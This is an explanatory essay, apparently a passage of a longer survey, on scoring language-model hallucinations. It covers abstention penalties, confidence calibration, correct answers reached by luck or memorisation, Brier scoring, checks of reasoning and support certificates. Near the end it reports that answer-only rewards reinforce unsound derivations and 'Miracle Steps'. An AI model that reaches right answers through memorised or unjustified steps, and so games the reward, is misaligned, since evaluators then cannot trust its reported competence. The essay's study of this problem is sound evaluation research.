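When the model had no documents, the three-way reward reduced wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5%, and right answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B had a larger drop in right answers, from 22.7% to 18.6%, while its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%. Another method trains a model to say "I don't know" to any question it gets wrong in 256 attempts. With this method, Qwen said "I don't know" far more often. It answered only 9.8% of the questions correctly and still gave more wrong answers than right ones.

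On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step reasoning questions, the models trained with the three-way reward gave more wrong answers than right ones in every setting, so they would have done better to abstain on every question. The training also taught a particular threshold for answering. About 70% of the answers that Llama attempted with documents were right, which is enough for a penalty of 1 but not for a penalty of 3, when its total score would be −12 per 100 questions.

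Wei and colleagues let whoever deploys the model choose the weight on abstention. If abstaining earns w instead of 0, the guessing threshold becomes (1 + w)/2, so a reward of 0.5 would move it to 75%.

Terven and colleagues got less clear results when they trained Qwen3-14B on 504 questions. They compared four versions of the training, including one with a fixed penalty and others in which the penalty varied with the threshold in the prompt. On TriviaQA, the untrained model with the threshold in its prompt averaged −0.141 points per question. The four trained versions averaged between −0.027 and +0.009, close to the zero a model would score by always abstaining. The ranking of the versions changed from one training run to the next, so the experiment doesn't show which is best.

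They point out that the model can learn from a higher threshold only when at least one of its sampled responses to a question abstains. If every response gives an answer, a higher threshold lowers every reward by the same amount, and comparing the rewards with their average cancels the change. A model that starts out always answering may therefore never learn what the threshold means.

An earlier set of their runs gives stronger evidence that the penalty matters. They compared Qwen3-14B trained with the penalised score against the same model trained with 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else. The penalised training raised the model's average score by 0.167 on TriviaQA and by 0.309 on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. On NQ-Open, the model still scored slightly lower than it would have by always abstaining.

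### Recognising a bad guess

A well-chosen penalty helps little if a model can't estimate its chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues argue, in a summary of their preprint published by OpenAI, that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that some models have information about when to abstain but don't act on it.

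Ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters were tested on answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definite answer, and others came with a passage that lacked the necessary information. No guess at these questions can be right, so abstaining is best whenever wrong answers are penalised.

Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible next word a score. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among words that begin an answer and subtracted the highest among words that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". A positive difference meant the model was leaning towards an answer. The sign of the difference matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

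The models leaned towards answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for a Qwen model to 41% for a Gemma model. But when an answerable question was randomly paired with an unanswerable one, the difference was larger for the answerable question about 81% of the time on average. The models therefore had some information about which questions they couldn't answer.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small part of each model, typically about 5% of its components. Components in the earlier layers pushed towards answering, and later ones pushed towards abstaining, often too weakly to override the earlier ones. A small classifier that used the activity of these components chose correctly 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did on their own. It also reduced unnecessary abstentions by a factor of 2.5. Similar gains appeared in models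 with 27 to 35 billion parameters, though these are much smaller than the largest commercial models.

Terven and colleagues also had more success with a separate component than with retraining the model. They left Qwen3-14B unchanged, had it propose an answer to each question, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The system showed the answer only if the estimate exceeded the threshold. As a baseline, they asked the model whether its answer was true and adjusted its confidence to match how often it was right on 500 other questions. They then trained a selector on 8,000 proposed answers labelled right or wrong.

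On TriviaQA, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the selector showed answers to 30.9% of the questions, compared with 20.2% for the baseline. Of the answers shown, 14.5% were wrong, compared with 23.0% for the baseline.

The selector also beat the baseline on NQ-Open, but it did not beat answering no questions at all. It showed answers to 9.5% of the questions, and 43.0% of these were wrong. Terven and colleagues had adjusted its confidence on TriviaQA and used it on NQ-Open without changes, so its confidence estimates, which were reliable on TriviaQA, were too high on NQ-Open.

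Some of the answers marked wrong were probably correct. In the audit of 150 responses mentioned earlier, 40 that the automatic grader had marked wrong were correct. The sample was not random, so it can't be used to estimate the grader's overall error rate, but a grader that rejects correct answers makes abstention look better than it is. With the reviewer's corrections, the selector's score on NQ-Open rose from −0.012 to −0.004, too close to zero to tell whether it was better or worse than abstaining.

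### Who should set the penalty?

No single penalty suits every use, which is an objection to all these scores. Someone who wants ideas for a quiz may be happy with a guess that is 30% likely to be right, while a pharmacist checking a dose may not accept one that is 95% likely. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm from an error, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users.

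"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the confidence threshold and the penalty in each question. For example, the evaluator tells the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points and "I don't know" scores 0. Even an arbitrary threshold is then fair, since every model receives the rule in advance.

Suppose a model can answer 40 out of 100 questions correctly, has a 70% chance of being right on each of another 20, and has almost no chance on the rest. If it answers the 20 uncertain questions and abstains on the last 40, it can expect 54 right answers and 6 wrong ones. That earns 48 points at a penalty of 1, 36 at a penalty of 3 and 0 at a penalty of 9. If it also abstains on the uncertain questions, it earns 40 points at every penalty. Unless the question states the penalty, the model has to use one policy throughout and will lose points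 under some of the rules. When the penalty is stated, it can answer the uncertain questions at a penalty of 1 and abstain on them at 3 and 9.

Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioural calibration. An evaluator can test it by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the rates of right and wrong answers, without asking the model for a probability. Kalai and colleagues want to add stated thresholds to the mainstream tests that developers already compete on. They argue that a separate hallucination test would have little influence if most other tests continued to reward guessing.

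The proposal makes the test fair, but it doesn't ensure that models follow the instruction. Terven and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-14B that they had trained with penalties matching the stated threshold, and a comparable version trained with a penalty that didn't depend on it. When they raised the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of TriviaQA questions answered fell by only 2.0 percentage points in the first version and 2.2 in the second. The selector, which applied the threshold to an explicit probability, cut its share from about 41% to 21%. At least for this model, a separate program followed the threshold much better than the model did.

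Outside tests, people rarely say how confident they want an answer to be, so developers still have to choose a default. A stated penalty also treats all wrong answers to a question as equally bad, so a birthday that is one day off loses as many points as one that is six months off. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their approach.

They also acknowledge that a model can express uncertainty without saying "I don't know", for example by hedging, leaving out a detail or asking a question. If a patient's record is partly illegible and there is a 20% chance that it mentions a penicillin allergy, a doctor would want to know. With equal weights, a summary that asserts the allergy has a higher expected cost than one that leaves it out. A much higher weight on omissions would reverse this, but the summary would then state as fact something that is probably false. The most useful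 reply would say that the record may mention an allergy and that someone should check, but a score with only three outcomes has no category for that reply.

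## Correct guesses that cost nothing

Suppose a model that has no information about Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday guesses a date at random and gets it right. Its hallucination cost is 0, the same as for a model that had read the date in a biography. Karpowicz calls such a reply a lucky hallucination. He concludes that minimising the cost is not enough.

The model that guessed the date and the model that knew it give identical replies, so any formula that uses only the reply and the ground truth must give them the same score. Changing the weights doesn't help, because K(r) and T(q) both contain only the right date, which leaves no fabricated or missing facts to weight. A different distance measure doesn't help either, because the distance from a set to itself is always zero. A penalty for every fact asserted would apply equally to both models. To tell them apart, the evaluator needs something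 else, such as more replies, a stated confidence, the reasoning behind the answer or the evidence for it.

Over many questions, guessing dates at random has an average cost of almost 2, about twice the cost of abstaining. But a model that is 55% sure of each answer is above the guessing threshold, so it should answer, and its score then doesn't distinguish correct guesses from facts it knew.

### True belief, knowledge and luck

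Philosophers have long asked what knowledge adds to being right. In Plato's *Meno* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates says that a man who has a correct opinion about the road to Larissa but has never travelled it will guide people there as well as a man who knows the way. Meno wonders why anyone should then prize knowledge more than true opinion. Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which according to legend ran away unless tied down. In the translation that Haslanger uses in *Text Analysis Presentation*, "an account of the reason why" ties down a true opinion.

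Socrates also distinguishes true opinion and knowledge from chance. He argues that only these two guide people rightly, because what happens by chance does not happen through human guidance. The randomly guessed birthday would therefore rank below the true opinion about the road.

Later philosophers often defined knowledge as justified true belief. Gettier (1963) showed in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* that a belief can be justified and true without being knowledge. In his first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he knows neither fact. His belief is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge.

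The second case includes a guess. Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford and no idea where his friend Brown is. He picks Barcelona at random and concludes that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

Duncan Pritchard has tried to define the kind of luck that rules out knowledge. He argues that knowledge requires a safe belief, one that is true and could not easily have been false if the person had formed it on the same basis. Lasonen-Aarnio's *Review of Duncan Pritchard's Epistemic Luck* illustrates this with Bertrand Russell's stopped clock. Someone gets the right time from a clock that stopped exactly 12 hours earlier. The clock could easily have stopped a few minutes sooner or later, and the same glance would then have produced a false belief.

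Safety is the easiest of these ideas to apply to a text generator, because an evaluator can run the model again and see whether it gives a wrong answer. Belief is harder to apply. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) investigates whether language models believe their own responses by supplying evidence and measuring how their confidence changes. With true evidence, the models were confident and accurate. With conflicting evidence, they responded inconsistently. Irrelevant evidence, which an ideal reasoner would ignore, lowered their confidence and accuracy.

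*Position* (2025) raises a more basic doubt about base models, which have only been pretrained. Given "Either Ann had lunch, or Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. Therefore", a base model continues with "Ann had lunch", which doesn't follow. The same circuits produce the same conclusion in other prompts where it does follow. The paper argues that we can't call the invalid conclusion a reasoning error, because that assumes the model was aiming for validity and not just plausible text. If so, its valid conclusions aren't achievements of reasoning either. The argument is weaker for assistants, which developers have trained further to give right answers.

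Philosophers also have no settled account of what makes a true belief lucky, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*. Mark Heller counts a true belief as lucky if it is false in even one of the possible situations that the context picks out. Applied strictly to a model, this standard would make a correct answer lucky if the model got the question wrong once in a thousand attempts.

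Mathematical truths cause a further difficulty. If the answer to a problem is 204, it could not have been anything else, so even a blind guess of 204 could not have been false. Pritchard replies that one must look at the basis of the belief, because blind guessing could easily have led to a different, false answer. *Pritchard's Epistemology and Necessary Truths* (2024) argues that his condition still has this problem, even if the belief must also come from an ability. Without settling this debate, evaluators can ask whether the same model would often have given a wrong answer in similar circumstances.

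### Asking the same question again

Language models usually pick each word at random from a range of likely ones, so the same prompt can produce different answers. An evaluator can collect many replies and average their costs. If the model always answers a single-fact question, the average approaches the expected cost given earlier, 2(1 − p). This is 0 for a model that is always right and 1.6 for one that picks among five equally likely dates. The second model will sometimes score 0 on a single reply, but its chance of being right five times in a row is 1 in 3,125.

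Jesson, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI*, treat hallucination as a probability over the responses a model might give. They showed Llama-2-7B, a long-outdated model, news items labelled World, Sports, Business or Science, and then an item about British canoeists. Six of its 24 responses were wrong, though several were near misses such as "Olympics". A single response would most likely have had a cost of 0, but the average cost over all 24 is 0.5.

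The paper's main contribution is a way to estimate this rate without an answer key. The model continues the list with invented examples of the same task. The researchers then check whether its answers to the original question still look likely given the longer list. If the model is unsure what the task is, its invented examples will vary and many of its answers will look out of place. The method assumes this variation reflects the model's real uncertainty, but a model that has confidently misunderstood the task will invent examples that fit its misunderstanding.

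Repeating a question can't reveal that the answer is a guess if the model makes the same guess every time. Suppose a model answers "1 January" whenever it doesn't know a birthday. This is right for about one person in 365, and the average cost for that person is still 0 after a thousand replies. The evaluator would discover the habit only by asking about other people.

Without an answer key, a stable error is just as hard to detect, which was a weakness of the consistency check in the *Nature* experiment. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam in five separate rounds. Some versions of the tasks contained a red herring, a passage added to mislead the model. It reduced the share of correct answers from 62.2% to 49.1%, but the models remained as consistent between rounds as before, and their explanations remained coherent. Anyone who relied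 on agreement between rounds would have missed the drop in accuracy.

The experiment also measures how fragile the correct answers were. The red herring reduced their number by about a fifth, although the tasks and their solutions were unchanged. An evaluator should therefore vary the prompt as well as repeat it to find out whether an answer could easily have been wrong.

### Scoring stated confidence

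A model could also report how sure it is. An evaluator then needs a score that doesn't reward exaggeration. A proper scoring rule is one under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually assigns to being right. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the standard example. For a stated confidence s, where lower scores are better,

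Brier score = (1 − s)² if the answer is right, and s² if it is wrong

If the answer really has a probability p of being right, the expected score is

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model's report doesn't affect the last term. The term (s − p)² is smallest when s equals p, so the model scores best by reporting honestly.

Suppose a model has narrowed each of 100 birthdays to five equally likely dates. It names one of the five each time and is right 20 times. The table compares an exaggerated confidence with an accurate one.

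| Stated confidence | Score for a right answer | Score for a wrong answer | Average over 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The Brier score reveals overconfidence over 100 questions but rewards it on each of the 20 lucky answers. On any one of those, the model that gives 90% confidence scores 0.01 and the calibrated model scores 0.64, where lower is better. A model that has learned the date and also gives 90% confidence scores the same 0.01.

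A model's confidence can match its average accuracy without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 40 out of 100 questions correctly and assigns 40% confidence to every answer, which gives it a Brier score of 0.24. If it assigned 100% to the right answers and 0% to the wrong ones, it would get a perfect score of 0.

Confidence can also change for bad reasons. *From Evidence to Belief* found that irrelevant evidence lowered it, so a low confidence score may reflect irrelevant text in the prompt rather than a guess.

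### Checking the reasoning

When an answer comes with a derivation, the evaluator can check the steps. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), people checked whether models' reasoning was sound on 146 olympiad-style mathematics problems with definite answers. The models' training had rewarded correct final answers.

| Source of the problems | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
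|---|---|---|---|
| CMO, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 |

The success rate was 80% by final answers alone, but 40% when the reasoning also had to be sound. None of the 13 correct answers to the International Mathematical Olympiad problems had a sound derivation. These results date from mid-2025, so they are weak evidence of how today's best models would do, but they show how much the two measures can differ.

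*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) covers a wider range of tasks, using 10,734 records of reasoning from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The reasoning was flawed in 50% of correct answers from Mistral-7B, 55% from Llama-3-8B and 69% from Qwen-2.5-7B. The share was highest on HotpotQA, averaging 68%, where a model has to combine facts from several articles. Reasoning counted as flawed if it scored below 0.8 on the paper's own scale, so the exact shares depend on that cut-off. Qwen may have done worst partly because it wrote longer chains of steps, which have more places for an error.

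The format of a question strongly affects how often bad reasoning ends in a right answer. A random birthday is right once in 365 attempts, but a random answer to a true/false question is right half the time. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) looked at outputs in which the answer, the reasoning or both were wrong. For a Gemma model on true/false questions, about 96% of these faulty outputs combined a right answer with wrong reasoning. On multiple-choice questions, a slightly wrong calculation may still be closest to the right option. A model can also choose "something else" correctly because its wrong result matches none of the listed numbers. This happened in about 11% of GPT-4o's faulty multiple-choice outputs.

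Models are less likely to succeed by lucky guessing when they must justify their answers. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models did very well when they only had to guess whether a proof was correct, but much worse when they had to justify their verdict in detail.

It is unclear whether a right answer with a bad derivation is always luck. When models take the right action but explain it wrongly, *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes their success as luck rather than knowledge, citing Ernest Sosa's distinction between success through competence and success by luck.

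*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) suggests another explanation. A "Miracle Step" is a sudden jump to the right answer that the preceding reasoning doesn't justify. When the experimenters asked models for the final answer alone, without any reasoning, the models were often right, especially on problems for which they had produced Miracle Steps. This is unlikely to be chance, because answers in the AIME, one of the two competitions used, can be any whole number from 0 to 999. The models had probably memorised the answers during pretraining and could recall them without being able to derive them.

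A memorised answer differs from a lucky guess because the model would probably give it again. But it isn't evidence that the model can solve similar problems. If an examiner changed a number in the problem, the memorised answer would be wrong, and the model would need a derivation it didn't have. The reasoning check detects memorisation, but the hallucination cost and repeated sampling don't.

A guess can also pass the check. Models sometimes answer a true/false question before writing their reasoning, so even a sound argument may not have influenced the answer. Many factual questions, such as those about birthdays, have no derivation to check.

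### Checking the support

For facts of that kind, an evaluator can ask whether the model had evidence for its answer. Karpowicz turns this question into a formal three-step test, which might be called a support certificate.

1. Someone chooses a body of authorised evidence, such as a set of vetted documents, without consulting the ground truth.
2. The evidence is extended by reasoning. Whatever follows from it in one step of limited difficulty joins the set, then whatever follows from the larger set, and so on until nothing new appears. The result is called the closure of the evidence.
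3. The response has support if every one of its response facts belongs to the closure.

An answer can have support even if no document states it. For example, if the evidence gives only the birth years of Watts and Terry, the closure still includes their age gap, because it follows from those years.

The test is computable if the response contains a finite number of facts, as any real reply does, and if a program exists that can correctly decide, for any claim and in finite time, whether it belongs to the closure. The certifier then runs this program on each claim in the response.

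The second condition is easy to meet for a finite database with simple rules that never introduce new objects, because a program can list the whole closure. It fails for some richer systems, such as ordinary first-order logic, where a program can eventually find a proof of any claim that follows from the evidence but may search forever if the claim doesn't follow. Karpowicz's limit on reasoning doesn't remove this difficulty by itself, because it applies to each step, not to the number of steps. Nobody has exact rules for documents in ordinary prose, so in practice a language model judges whether the documents support a claim, and it makes the kinds of mistake described earlier for judges.

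Karpowicz also proves that a certifier that works for every possible response must have all the information in the closure, either from its own observations of the model or from outside. This is because one could find out exactly which claims are in the closure by giving the certifier single-claim responses, one after another, and reading its verdicts. A certifier for a narrower range of responses, such as replies about birthdays, could work with less information.

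The certificate doesn't use the ground truth, so it can't guarantee truth. The middle two rows of the table show Karpowicz's examples, one for each kind of mismatch. The other two rows cover the remaining possibilities. The ground truth contains one fact in every row.

| Reply and evidence | Supported? | True? | Cost J |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" as Australia's capital; a document names it | Yes | Yes | 0 |
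| "Canberra" as Australia's capital; the documents cover only population and large cities | No | Yes | 0 |
| "100°C" as the boiling point of water on top of Everest; a document wrongly gives this figure for every altitude | Yes | No | 2 |
| "Sydney" as Australia's capital; the documents cover only population and large cities | No | No | 2 |

Water boils at about 70°C at the top of Everest. If a model answers "100°C" because the document gives that figure, the answer is faithful to the evidence and the error is in the document.

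Karpowicz treats the unsupported answer "Canberra" as a lucky hallucination, but this stretches the idea of luck because, as he explains, the answer came from the model's memory. A model that has seen the name of Australia's capital thousands of times will give it reliably, so its answer is unlike a randomly guessed birthday. The certificate rejects both answers because the documents don't support them. An operator can avoid this by authorising part of the model's own knowledge as evidence, which Karpowicz allows, but someone then has to decide which parts of that knowledge are sound.

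The certificate can also accept an answer that is true by luck if the documents contain a falsehood. Suppose the authorised documents are a letter from the company's president promising Jones the job and a note that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. A model concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. The documents entail this answer, so it has support, and it is true, so its cost is 0. But it is true only because Smith gets the job instead and also has ten coins in his pocket, as in Gettier's original case.

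Conflicting documents also cause a problem, because the theory assumes that adding evidence never invalidates an earlier conclusion. Karpowicz notes that reasoning without this property would need a more complex treatment. If one biography gives a birthday as 3 July and another gives 15 June, the closure contains both dates, and either answer from a model would count as fully supported. A newspaper's correction would not remove the original error from the closure.

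Despite these gaps, the certificate has a practical advantage over the cost because it can be used when nobody knows the right answer. Karpowicz discusses a system built on a similar idea for questions about a trusted set of documents. Because models asked to cite such documents may invent quotations, the system first retrieves passages and shows them to the user word for word, then has a model summarise them. The user can check the summary against the passages. However, the retrieval step may still miss a relevant document, the summary may add a causal link that the passages don't contain, and a user without specialist knowledge may not notice.

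### Does luck matter if the answer is right?

If someone wants to send Kalai a birthday card, a lucky guess at the date gets it there on the right day. The *Meno* makes the same point, that true opinion is as useful as knowledge for as long as it is true. On this view, a correct guess should have a hallucination cost of 0, because the cost measures what is wrong with a reply and a correct guess contains no error.

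The reply to this argument is that people usually score a model's answers to find out whether to trust the next one, and luck doesn't help them predict that. Suppose 1,000 models know nothing about a subject and guess on ten true/false questions. On average, about one of them gets all ten right, for a total cost of 0. That model would still get five of the next ten questions wrong on average. A model that knew the subject would also have a total cost of 0 on the first ten, but it would keep answering correctly.

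A longer test solves much of this problem. The chance of guessing 100 true/false answers correctly is less than one in 10³⁰, so a low average cost on a large set of new questions is hard to achieve by luck. This is a good reason not to require a support certificate for every benchmark answer. A longer test doesn't help if the questions were in the training data, as with the Miracle Steps, or if a flawed method works well on the test and badly elsewhere.

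Lucky guesses also matter more in training than in testing. A reward based on the hallucination cost gives a correct answer full marks even when its derivation is unsound, so training reinforces unsound derivations along with sound ones. *Right Is Not Enough* presents its results as a warning about this kind of training.

A cost of 0 means the date is right, but only someone who already has the date can calculate the cost. So even the person sending the birthday card has to first judge the answer by other means, such as the model's record on similar questions or a source that gives the date.
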